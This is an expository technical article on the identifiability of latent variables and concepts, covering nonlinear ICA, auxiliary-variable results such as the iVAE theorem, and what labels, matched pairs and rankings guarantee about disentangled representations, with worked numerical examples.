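# Sparse human labels and the identifiability of concepts

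## Why can data alone leave a concept undetermined?

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited observations would determine all of its unknown parts, and unidentifiable if different settings of those parts would produce exactly the same observations. Identifiability matters most for models with latent variables, which help generate the data but are never observed. It is an old problem in factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. It arises again in neural networks, which learn internal variables from raw images or text. An obvious way to find out what those variables represent is to have someone label a few examples and look for the variable that matches. Labelling takes effort, and people can hardly label some properties at all, so it helps to know first how much the unlabelled data can determine.

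Suppose a program draws one coloured figure on a plain background. For each picture, it picks a size, a shape and a colour independently at random, and a fixed rule turns these choices into pixels. The choices are the latent variables z, the rule is the mixing function f, and the picture is x = f(z). Anyone who has only the pictures must infer z from x without knowing f.

A concept is a property that a person has in mind, such as being large, or being both large and red. In the model, it is a latent variable or a function of several. An anchor label is the value a person gives a concept for one example ("this one is large") to tie a learned variable to that concept. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a concept from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The intended concept is the one the labeler wants captured. A rival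 concept is a different one that fits all the available data and labels just as well.

### Identifiability and what it leaves over

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting of the parameters θ. It is identifiable if equal observed distributions imply equal parameters:

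P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂

Their example is a coin toss. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. Now suppose a computer simulates the toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 69% when μ = 1 and σ = 2, and also when μ = 10 and σ = 20. A billion tosses would give that percentage to several decimal places but wouldn't determine μ.

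The definition does not refer to a learning algorithm. A bigger network or a better optimiser fits the distribution of x more closely, but that distribution is the same under both settings. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) explain what this means for deep generative models, where f is a neural network. Training makes the model's distribution over x match the data, but in general it guarantees nothing else about what the model has learned, including which latent values it assigns to a given picture.

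Most purposes don't require strict identifiability. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use a looser notion, under which equal distributions need only imply parameters that are equivalent in some stated sense. How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on which transformations that equivalence allows. "Up to permutation" means that the learned variables are the right ones in an unknown order. "Up to rescaling" means that their units, and often their signs, are unknown, so larger figures might get smaller numbers. Neither matters much, because each learned variable still tracks one thing. "Up to an invertible linear map" is a far weaker guarantee, because every learned variable may then be a weighted sum of size and colour, and none of them need match anything a person has a word for.

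### Rotating the hidden variables

The best-known failure needs only two latent variables. Let z₁ be size and z₂ be colour (on a scale from blue to red), and let them be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on how far the point (z₁, z₂) lies from the origin. Now turn the axes by any angle φ:

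z₁′ = z₁ cos φ + z₂ sin φ

z₂′ = −z₁ sin φ + z₂ cos φ

A rotation preserves distances, so the rotated pair has the same density as the original and is also a pair of independent standard normal variables.

Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6) gives a figure with size 1.2 and colour 0.5 the new coordinates 1.26 and −0.32. The squares add up to 1.69 and the density is 0.068 for both pairs of coordinates. A model can produce the same picture from the new coordinates by rotating them back before it applies f. In one model, then, the program picks a size and a colour, and in the other it picks two blends, the first made of 0.8 parts size and 0.6 parts colour. Every picture is equally likely under both models, whatever the angle, so nobody can work out from pictures alone which axes are right.

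Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument for the case where f is linear. Means and covariances completely describe normally distributed data. Ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, which give 55 equations for the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix. The 45 missing equations correspond to the 45 degrees of freedom of a rotation in ten dimensions.

For linear mixing, this ambiguity is specific to the normal distribution. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and if the square is tilted, its horizontal and vertical coordinates are no longer independent. More generally, if f is linear and invertible and at most one of the independent latent variables is normal, the data determine the latent variables up to order and scale. This result underlies independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals.

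Pictures are not linear functions of size and colour, though, and once f may be any smooth invertible function the problem returns for every distribution. Khemakhem and colleagues give the recipe. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, convert the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, rotate, and then undo the first two steps. Suppose size and colour are both uniform between 0 and 1, and take two pictures that differ only in size:

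| | Picture A (size, colour) | Picture B (size, colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.885, 0.691 | 0.500, 0.691 |
| As normal values | 1.20, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.50 |
| After the rotation | 1.26, −0.32 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Back to the uniform scale | 0.896, 0.374 | 0.618, 0.655 |

The change in size alone altered both new variables. Yet across the whole collection, the new variables are uniform and independent, just as size and colour are.

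Shape takes a few separate values, so this recipe does not work for it as it stands, but a cruder one sometimes does. Suppose the program draws a square or a circle, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. Define a variable "match" that is true for red squares and blue circles. Match is independent of shape, and the two together determine the colour, so a program that picked shape and match independently would produce the same pictures equally often. If both the shapes and the colours come in unequal proportions, match depends on each of them, which rules out this particular alternative.

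### The general results

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than the trivial ways of the linear case. The construction goes back to work by Darmois in the early 1950s and can be illustrated with height and weight. The first variable is height, and the second is each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height those percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the second variable is independent of the first, and the two together determine weight. Height and weight-for-height are therefore independent components of the data, but so are weight and height-for-weight, and so is any pair that starts from an arbitrary blend of the two. With more variables, each new component is a percentile given all the earlier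 ones. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that any single observed coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel in a collection of pictures, can then pass for one of the hidden causes, which they call absurd.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; version published in 2019) bears directly on concepts. A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if a change in one latent variable changes only one learned variable. The paper proves that for any vector z of two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions g for which g(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of g(z) depends on every component of z. A method that receives only the data x cannot tell whether z or g(z) produced it, and a representation that is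 disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. The proof uses the percentile-and-rotation recipe with an explicit family of matrices, one for each number α between 0 and 0.5. In two dimensions, α = 0.1 gives the weights 0.8 and 0.6 used above, apart from a sign.

Both results depend on making few assumptions. The 1999 theorem allows f to be any function and assumes that the data points are separate draws from one fixed distribution. The 2019 theorem needs independent latent variables, although Khemakhem and colleagues show that the same ambiguity arises for any fixed distribution of z when f is unrestricted. Further assumptions can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also found that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if f preserves angles and some other conditions hold. Kivva and colleagues assume that z follows a mixture of normal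 distributions and that f is piecewise linear, as many neural networks are, and they recover both up to a linear map and a shift. Their model family can approximate any distribution, however, so a good fit is weak evidence that the real process has the assumed form. The other way to restore identifiability is to observe something besides x, such as a time stamp or another auxiliary variable that changes the distribution of z.

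In practice a training procedure may still favour one solution. Much of the evidence concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress each input into a few latent variables and reconstruct the input from them. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) found that the usual training objective favours certain axes, but not if the approximate distribution over the latent variables can be any multivariate normal. On standard test sets these axes happen to match the factors that generated the images. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) altered those images slightly while leaving every factor intact, and the leading VAE methods no longer found the factors. The axes that suit the objective therefore need not match the intended concept. Even on unaltered images, the preference is not very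 dependable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections with known factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

### Two questions a label might answer

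Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) note in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that the 2019 theorem does not apply to labels, because labels are observations of z. A label might settle two questions that are easily confused. The first is which variables exist, that is, whether the program picks a size and a colour or the two blends. The second is which variable, or which function of several, a human word refers to.

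If an assumption or an auxiliary variable has determined the variables up to order and sign, attaching the words "size" and "colour" to them means choosing from a finite list. There are eight possible arrangements for two variables and about 3.7 billion for ten, whereas the possible rotations form a continuum. The choice produces an alignment map, which records which learned variable corresponds to which human concept and on what scale. If the data determine a variable's scale only up to an increasing function, the map must also specify that function.

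Someone can also find a concept in a network without learning anything about which axes are the true ones. In the rotated model, size equals 0.8 z₁′ − 0.6 z₂′. A linear probe can learn those weights from labelled pictures, even though neither z₁′ nor z₂′ is size.

Even perfect knowledge of z does not determine what a word means. "Large" might refer to size alone, or it might mean large for a figure of that shape, which depends on both size and shape. The pictures are the same under either meaning. Labels can distinguish the two, but only if they include shapes with different standards for "large", since labels for circles alone fit both meanings.

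## How does an auxiliary variable make hidden variables recoverable?

Suppose the drawing program has two settings, and we record which one produced each picture. The setting is an auxiliary variable u, which is an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables. At u = 0, size and colour are independent normal variables with variance 1, as before. At u = 1, the only change is that size has variance 4. The rule f that turns sizes and colours into pixels is the same in both settings.

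At u = 0 the axes can still turn freely. At u = 1, turning them by an angle t gives the new coordinates a covariance of

−4 sin t cos t + sin t cos t = −1.5 sin 2t

For the 37-degree rotation used earlier, the covariance is −1.44, a correlation of about −0.58. A rival program that used the two blends as its latent variables would therefore need them to be independent at one setting and correlated at the other. If the latent variables must be independent at each setting, t can only be a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations swap size and colour or flip their signs, and an alignment map can undo both changes.

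Not every change of setting would help. If size and colour both had variance 4 at u = 1, their joint distribution would be a wider copy of the old one, and any rotation would still produce independent variables. Changing an average doesn't help here either. If both variances stay at 1 and the average size rises by 3, the averages after the rotation are 2.4 and −1.8, but the rotated variables are still independent, so the rival program fits both settings.

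### The model and the theorem

The example deals only with rotations, and when f is nonlinear a rival model may bend the axes as well as turn them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, gave a general treatment that covers bending too, and Khemakhem and colleagues built on it with a version for variational autoencoders, the identifiable VAE or iVAE. In the iVAE model, the n latent variables are independent of one another once u is known, and each has a density of the form

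p(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) λᵢₖ(u))

Statisticians call this an exponential family. Each latent variable has k sufficient statistics, the functions T, and u affects the distribution only through their coefficients λ (Z makes the density integrate to 1). For a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), so k = 2. If the mean is always zero, z² is enough and k = 1. The picture is x = f(z) plus noise, and f must be injective, which means no two settings of the latent variables give the same noiseless picture.

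Independence given u is weaker than independence overall. If one setting of u makes figures both larger and redder on average, large figures will tend to be red across the whole collection, and the model allows that.

The main theorem also needs u to take at least nk + 1 values, u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the following matrix is invertible:

L = [λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀)]

Each column lists how all nk coefficients change when u moves from u₀ to another value. The matrix is invertible if no column is a weighted sum of the others, so that the changes go in nk genuinely different directions. There are also some technical conditions on the noise and on the statistics. Now take any two models that give the same distribution of x at every value of u, and let z and z̃ be the latent values they assign to the same picture. Then

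T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where A is an invertible matrix and c a vector, both the same for all pictures.

This still allows blends, because A can be any invertible matrix. Two further theorems in the paper show that each learned variable depends on a single true latent variable if k is at least 2 and the functions involved are smooth enough, or if k = 1 and the statistics both rise and fall (as z² does). If the latent variables are normal and only their means change with u, then k = 1 and the statistic is z itself, which only rises. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the blends cannot be removed in this case.

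### Subtracting log-densities

The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Add a third setting, u = 2, at which the colours have variance 4 and the sizes variance 1. There are two latent variables with one statistic each, so three settings are enough. Ignoring noise, the log-density of a picture x is

log p(x | u) = log |det J(x)| + Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u) + zᵢ² λᵢ(u)]

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹ and measures how much f⁻¹ stretches space around x. Nobody can compute this term without knowing f, but it is the same at every setting, and so is Q. Both therefore disappear when one log-density is subtracted from another:

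log p(x | u = 1) − log p(x | u = 0) = 0.375 z₁² − 0.693

log p(x | u = 2) − log p(x | u = 0) = 0.375 z₂² − 0.693

The factor 0.375 is the change in −1/(2σ²) when the variance goes from 1 to 4. Someone with enough pictures could measure everything on the left-hand sides. For the figure with size 1.2 and colour 0.5, the density at u = 1 is 0.858 times the density at u = 0, and solving the first equation gives z₁² = 1.44. At u = 2 the ratio is 0.549, which gives z₂² = 0.25. The calculation would be the same even if the pixels were an extremely complicated function of size and colour.

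That calculation used the true coefficients, which in practice nobody knows. A rival model has its own coefficients and statistics, but it must reproduce the same nk measured differences. Written together, the equations are

Lᵀ T(z) = L̃ᵀ T̃(z̃) + b

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the theorem's conclusion. The full proof has a step before this one to deal with the noise, which blurs both models in the same way and so can be undone for both, and a step afterwards to show that A is invertible.

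In the failing example, the two extra settings give size and colour the variances (4, 4) and (9, 9). Both equations then contain only z₁² + z₂², which stays the same under any rotation. The columns of L are (0.375, 0.375) and (0.444, 0.444), so its determinant is zero.

A cannot blend the variables when the statistic is z². Suppose a rival model with the same statistics had z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c. The slope of the left side is zero along the line where z₁ = 0. If a and b were both nonzero, the slope of the right side would be zero only at the point where z̃₁ and z̃₂ are both zero. A smooth invertible change of coordinates cannot turn a line into a point, so a or b must be zero, and the size of z₁ depends on only one learned variable. With the statistic z, the slope is never zero, so this argument does not apply, which is consistent with the failure of moving averages.

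Khemakhem and colleagues point out that L is almost always invertible if u changes the coefficients randomly and independently. In their example, the two variances are u and u², and any three different positive values of u make L invertible. L can easily fail to be invertible if the changes are systematic, for example when a setting scales everything at once.

Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a related theorem without assuming an exponential family. It recovers each latent variable up to an invertible function, but requires 2n + 1 values of u across which the first and second derivatives of the log-densities change in 2n independent directions. They call this variability assumption the only one they make that is not weak or natural. Their proof also yields a training method in which a network learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. With unlimited data, the network's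 hidden units converge on the latent variables.

These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Khemakhem and colleagues tested their iVAE in simulations with five latent variables and 40 settings, each with 1,000 data points. The variables it recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did poorly. An older method, which trains a network to predict u from x, failed when the average of one variable revealed u. The network predicted u accurately without separating the variables, so accurate label prediction is not evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) reports earlier work in which the iVAE sometimes failed by ignoring the observations.

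The published version of the iVAE paper also extended the theorem to discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that a similar claim is true. The theorem therefore covers continuous data such as pixel intensities but not text, which is a sequence of discrete symbols.

### What a human label would have to do

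Hyvärinen et al. and Khemakhem et al. both list class labels among the possible choices of the auxiliary variable u. The proof compares densities at the same x for different values of u, so it needs the distribution of pictures at each value, and a few dozen labelled pictures are far too few to determine it. Labelling more pictures solves this problem if labelers skip pictures at random, because the labelled ones still have the right distribution at each u. But if labelers skip every picture that is too hard to judge, the differences in log-density are missing for those pictures, however many easy ones they label.

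The label also needs enough values:

| What u changes | Values needed for 2 latent variables | For 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of normal variables (k = 1) | 3 | 11 |
| Means and variances of normal variables (k = 2) | 5 | 21 |
| Densities of no assumed family | 5 | 21 |

A yes-or-no label has two values, which satisfies the iVAE theorem only if there is one latent variable with one statistic, leaving nothing to disentangle. Sun, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations*, show that the 2n + 1 condition fails if even one changing latent variable has fewer than three different distributions across the values of u. With only two distributions, the changes in its first and second derivatives always occur in the same proportion, so two columns of the matrix that must be invertible are multiples of each other.

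Several yes-or-no labels can be combined into one auxiliary variable u with more values. Five labels have 32 combinations, more than the 21 needed for ten latent variables. But if each label adds a fixed amount to the coefficients λ regardless of the other labels, five labels change λ in at most five independent directions. The matrix L needs 20 such directions, so at least 20 labels would be necessary. The combinations help only to the extent that the labels interact in their effect on λ.

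Fewer values can be enough if something else limits the possible models. Sun and colleagues prove that n + 1 values separate the latent variables that change with u, as a group, from those that don't. If someone knows in advance that a label shifts only one variable, that group has one member and two values may be enough. In the earlier example, where the average size rises by 3, the log-density differs between the settings by 3z₁ − 4.5. In a rival model where only one variable changes, this difference depends only on that variable, so the variable must be a function of size. This rules out the rotated model, because both of its averages move. However, the label doesn't help separate the variables it leaves unchanged. If colour and position are both normal and neither depends on the label, they can still be rotated into each other.

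A similar assumption is plausible for some biological data. In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) use experiments that disable a gene or apply a drug, then measure each cell's gene expression and read a barcode identifying the intervention. The intervention is u, and the latent variables stand for biological processes. In their model, the latent variables are normally distributed, and each intervention changes only the averages of a few of them. The iVAE theorem does not guarantee recovery when only the averages change, but earlier theory shows that such sparse effects can make the variables recoverable up to order under weaker conditions.

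Restricting f can also reduce the number of settings needed. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that f is an invertible causal model without loops, so the observed variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones and on its own latent variable. Three sufficiently different settings are then enough for any number of latent variables. Pictures of coloured figures don't have that structure, because one pixel doesn't cause the next.

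Finally, the label has to affect the latent variables in different ways. A label such as "high quality" might have many grades and still fail because it goes with more variation in all the latent variables at once, as in the settings with variances (4, 4) and (9, 9).

### Labels that modulate and labels that report

The program's setting influences size and colour before the picture exists, so a label of this kind modulates the latent variables. Most human labels, including the anchor labels defined earlier, are reports made after the picture exists. For example, a person looks at the finished picture and reports that the figure is large.

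Reports fit the theorem badly because an auxiliary variable u must contain information that the observed data x does not. In a supplement to their paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues consider a u computed from x. Suppose one observed variable is the sum of two latent variables, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and u = x₁. Once u is known, z₁ equals u − z₂, so the latent variables are completely dependent and the model's central assumption fails. More generally, they point out that anyone can compute functions of x, so if an arbitrary one could serve as u, x alone would be enough to recover the latent variables, which contradicts the older impossibility results.

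An accurate report of size is also a function of the picture, but size and colour are still independent among the figures labelled "large" and among those labelled "small". The person contributes the choice of function, since the unlabelled pictures don't show which function of the pixels amounts to "large". But this label has only two values. It also cuts the range of sizes in two, whereas the exponential family in the theorem requires the same range at every u.

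The difficulty about the range disappears if labelers waver over medium sizes. Suppose the probability of the answer "large" is 1/(1 + e^(−az₁)) for some positive number a. The difference in log-density between the two labels is then az₁ plus a constant. In principle, the labels therefore determine size up to scale and shift, but give no information about colour.

Two independent latent variables become dependent given a label that depends on both. Suppose half the figures are large and half are red, independently, and people label the ones that are both large and red. Among the unlabeled figures, no large figure is red, but half of the small ones are. A model that assumes independence given this label would be wrong about the true variables, and might fit better with a different pair.

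In the extreme case, a report gives the exact value of a latent variable. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) describes such a case, in which a label groups recordings of the same physical system and the system's hidden factor has one fixed value. The distribution of the factor given the label is a single point. This is outside the continuous families that the iVAE theorem covers, and the paper treats it as a limiting case.

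A label can either modulate the hidden variables or report on them. A modulating label can determine which variables exist, but it does not name them. A report attaches a word to something in the picture, but may not help separate the remaining variables. The same word can play either role. If "beach" records where the photographer was standing, it is a modulating label, because the location influences the light and colours in the photograph. If a labeler writes "beach" after seeing sand and blue water, the label is a report that depends on several latent variables, which makes the independence assumption doubtful.

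### Recovering latent variables without u

Suppose someone pools the pictures from the first two settings and throws the notes away. The setting is now a latent variable too, and the original latent variables follow a mixture of two normal distributions, one with variances (1, 1) and one with (4, 1). The result of Kivva and colleagues for such mixtures and piecewise linear f applies here. It works because a mixture of normal distributions determines its components, and it doesn't require anyone to observe the setting or know how many settings there are.

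The linear map that this result leaves undetermined can still mix size and colour. Ruling out this mixing takes two more assumptions, that the latent variables are independent within each component and that there are two components between which every latent variable's variance changes by a different ratio. In the example, the ratios are 4 for size and 1 for colour, and the variables are recoverable up to order, scale and shift. With variances (4, 4), both ratios are 4 and the second assumption fails, as it did when u was observed.

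*Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) applies the result to a model that sorts patients into classes by how their health develops. The result would determine the proportions of the classes and the typical course of each, but it would determine the latent quantities that describe how the classes differ only up to a linear map and a shift. The remaining linear map doesn't matter for grouping patients, but it does matter for interpreting a single latent axis.

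Kivva and colleagues show by example that the result fails if either the mixture assumption or the restriction on f is dropped. Identifiability can also fail when f sends too many latent values to the same observation. For example, suppose f is the absolute value and there are two equally weighted mixtures of three narrow bumps, one with centres at −2, −1 and 3 and the other at −2, 1 and 3. Both mixtures produce the same data, but no rescaling and shift turns one into the other.

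*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions, allowing f to jump and to send different latent values to the same observation. It mainly requires that no linear map with a shift, except the identity, leave the latent mixture unchanged. A mixture of two components with randomly chosen means, variances and weights almost always meets this requirement, whereas the iVAE theorem needs more than 2n observed values of u for n normal variables whose means and variances change with u. The amount of data needed grows quickly as the mixture gets closer to having a symmetry. In a one-dimensional family that Wu examined, a statistical test needed 29 samples to tell the true f from a competitor when the mixture was far from symmetric, and 29,211 when it was nearly symmetric.

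Real data provide some evidence that mixture models reach stable answers. Kivva and colleagues trained one ten times on images of handwritten digits from different starting points. The learned variables correlated across runs at about 0.7 on a strict measure and above 0.9 on a looser one. Runs should agree if the model is identifiable, but they could agree on axes that match no concept a person has in mind.

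## What does labelling one concept guarantee?

Suppose someone records the exact size of the figure in every picture the drawing program makes. A network then learns to draw such pictures from its own variables z̃₁, z̃₂ and z̃₃, and training forces z̃₁ to match the recorded size. People could then read a figure's size from z̃₁, or increase z̃₁ to enlarge the figure without changing anything else. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that the labels make z̃₁ reliable for reading the size but not for changing the size alone.

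### Consistency and restrictiveness

Write f̃ for the network's drawing function and r for its other two variables taken together. Let size(x) be the true size of the figure in picture x, and let other(x) be its true colour and shape. The variable z̃₁ is consistent with size if fixing z̃₁ fixes the size:

E[(size(f̃(z̃₁, r)) − size(f̃(z̃₁, r′)))²] = 0

Here r and r′ are two separate draws of the other variables, made while z̃₁ keeps one value. The variable z̃₁ is restricted to size if changing it changes nothing except the size:

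E[‖other(f̃(z̃₁, r)) − other(f̃(z̃₁′, r))‖²] = 0

This time z̃₁ and z̃₁′ are separate draws, made while r stays the same. A variable with both properties disentangles size.

A simpler program, with two sizes, two colours and one shape, is enough to separate the properties. Half the figures are large and half are red, independently. A rival network draws the same pictures from size and a "match" variable like the one in the first section:

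| z̃₁ (size) | z̃₂ (match) | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| large | yes | large, red |
| large | no | large, blue |
| small | yes | small, blue |
| small | no | small, red |

Each picture appears a quarter of the time, as it should, and z̃₁ always equals the size label, so no number of labelled pictures can rule this network out. But if someone changes z̃₁ from large to small and leaves match at "yes", a large red figure becomes a small blue one. So z̃₁ is consistent with size but not restricted to it.

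Match is restricted to colour, because changing match at a given size changes only the colour. But it isn't consistent with colour, because "yes" means red for large figures and blue for small ones.

Both properties can also be defined for networks that take pictures as input. There, z̃₁ is consistent if the figure's colour and shape do not affect the size the network outputs. Anyone with suitable pairs of pictures can measure this without knowing any figure's true size.

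### Labels, pairs and rankings

The positive theorem covers three kinds of human input. People can label each picture with its size, collect matched pairs of pictures that share a size but otherwise vary freely, or rank two pictures by which figure is larger. Pairs and rankings are often easier to supply than labels. Shu and colleagues point out that photographing different people in the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses, and that comparing two objects is easier than measuring them with a ruler.

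With any of these inputs, z̃₁ is consistent with size if the network exactly reproduces the joint distribution of the pictures and the human input. The theorem also assumes that a picture determines all of its true latent variables, along with some technical conditions. For labels, the proof uses the fact that the size measured from a real picture equals its label. If the network's pictures and values of z̃₁ have the same joint distribution as the real pictures and labels, the size measured from a generated picture must equal z̃₁, so the other variables can't affect it. Similarly, real matched pairs never differ in size, so generated pairs that share z̃₁ can't either.

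Labels, rankings and matched pairs differ in how much of the alignment map they supply. Labels give z̃₁ the same units as size. With rankings, z̃₁ could be any increasing function of size, and with matched pairs it could also decrease as size increases. The labels must also be values of the concept itself. If people only write "large" or "small", the guarantee applies to that two-valued property and not to size in centimetres.

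Shu and colleagues prove that none of these inputs, applied to one concept, is sufficient for restrictiveness. Their counterexample uses an angle and a point chosen uniformly from a disc. A second model uses the same angle but also rotates the disc by that angle. Rotating a uniform disc doesn't change its distribution, so the second model produces the same data and the same labels for the angle. Yet changing its angle from 0 to 90 degrees also moves the point, for example from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5).

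"Sufficient" here means that a single training method must succeed for every process in a broad class that could have produced the data. A method that happens to learn size and colour rather than size and match would fail if the real program picked a size and a match and worked out the colour from them. The labelled pictures would be the same whether the program picked size and colour or size and match.

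### Combining guarantees

Labels for one concept can still contribute to a full guarantee. Write C(size) if the learned variable for size is consistent with size, and R(size) if it is restricted to size. The same notation works for groups, so C(colour, shape) means that fixing both of those learned variables fixes both colour and shape. Shu and colleagues prove these rules:

- C for a group is equivalent to R for all the variables outside it.
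- If two groups have C, so do their union and their intersection. The same is true of R.
- If every single variable has C, every variable is disentangled. The same is true of R.

In the full program, size labels give C(size). By the first rule this is also R(colour, shape), so changing the other two learned variables never alters the size. Disentangling size also requires R(size), which is equivalent to C(colour, shape). People could obtain it by labelling colour and shape as well, or by collecting pairs of pictures that differ only in size. Such pairs share colour and shape, so the positive theorem gives C(colour, shape), and size is disentangled without any colour or shape labels. In the two-size program, a large red figure paired with a small red one is evidence against the rival network, because that network has to change both size and match to draw the pair.

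Pairs in which only size changes may be hard to find. If size and colour change in one collection of pairs, and size and shape change in another, the intersection rule still gives R(size).

Some of the rules also require that any combination of values can be reached from any other by changing one group at a time, passing only through combinations that occur. Suppose every large figure is red and every small one is blue. Size and colour can't change separately, so each learned variable counts as restricted by default. But changing both together might still turn circles into squares, so the union rule fails. Milder correlations between concepts don't cause this problem.

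Some properties, such as the background of a photograph, may also be impossible for anyone to label or match. Shu and colleagues collect these into one nuisance variable and show that the rules still hold, but only after they weaken restrictiveness so that a change in z̃₁ may alter the nuisance variable too. If colour were the nuisance variable in the two-size program, the rival network would satisfy this weaker condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover properties that people can't judge.

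### A correlation that labels do not explain

Shu and colleagues tested the theory with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their main single-concept experiments used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes that vary in six factors: object size, object type, object colour, floor colour, wall colour and viewing angle. For each factor, they trained 32 models on labels, 32 on pairs that shared only that factor, 32 on pairs that differed only in it, and 32 on rankings. Six experiments on the intersection rule added 16 models each, for a total of 864.

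The consistency score measures how much a learned variable differs between two pictures that share the factor, relative to two random pictures. A score of 1 means that the other factors do not influence the learned variable. The results agreed with the theory except in one of the six intersection experiments. The researchers traced that failure to a design setting that kept the GAN from matching the data. In further experiments on five image collections, networks trained on pairs or rankings for every factor had consistently high disentanglement scores, and on some measures they did better than networks trained with full labels.

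Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the 864 networks, although neither property implies the other and each network had received human input aimed at one property of one factor. The theory doesn't predict this correlation. Shu and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others, but they don't know why the bias takes this form. The correlation doesn't always hold. In a public library of trained models, they found one with a variable that determined the object's colour but also changed its type, and another with a variable that changed only the colour, but the resulting colour also depended on other variables.

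They think the correlation misled earlier researchers, many of whom observed or believed that labels or shared pairs for one factor were enough to disentangle it. A typical project trained a network to separate content from style using labels for content alone. The style may well have stayed the same when researchers changed the content variable, but the labels were equally compatible with a network in which the style would have changed. The success depended partly on the architecture and the data, so it isn't guaranteed to carry over to other networks or to concepts that are harder to inspect.

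*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proposes a condition that might be relevant: factors are identifiable if they move the data in perpendicular directions and all combinations of their values are possible. The model with the rotating disc violates the first requirement, because changing the angle moves the point within the plane of the other two variables. However, a plain rotation of two normal variables can satisfy both requirements. A training bias towards perpendicular directions would favour the true model over the rotating disc, but explaining the correlation on Shapes3D this way would require direct evidence that GANs have such a bias.

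### Pairs with unknown differences

For the pairs so far, someone had to know which concept the two pictures shared. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its pairs share some latent variables and differ in k others, and nobody records which ones differ. Two nearby frames of a video are an example.

Pictures A and B in the first section's table differed only in size, but both rotated variables differed between them. If a model must explain each pair by changing a single variable, it can't use the rotated ones. The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and continuous with the same distribution, that f is smooth and invertible, and that k is known and constant. Every model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs has the right variables, up to order and a one-to-one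 change of each scale.

Another assumption is that, for each latent variable, there is some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs. This is easy to satisfy with three variables and one change per pair, but harder with more variables. With ten variables and one change, each pair leaves nine unchanged, and any two sets of nine overlap in at least eight, so at least five variables would have to change. The assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice.

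Their algorithm doesn't need k. For each pair, it compares the two encodings one variable at a time, treats the variables that differ least as shared, and averages them across the pair. They trained more than 15,000 models on five image collections, including photographs of a robot, and found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. People still have to supply an alignment map.

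Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2026). One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five concepts. They assume that a language model's activations are a linear function of the concepts, so the difference between two activation vectors is a linear function of the concept changes. They look for a description of these differences that uses as few concept changes as possible.

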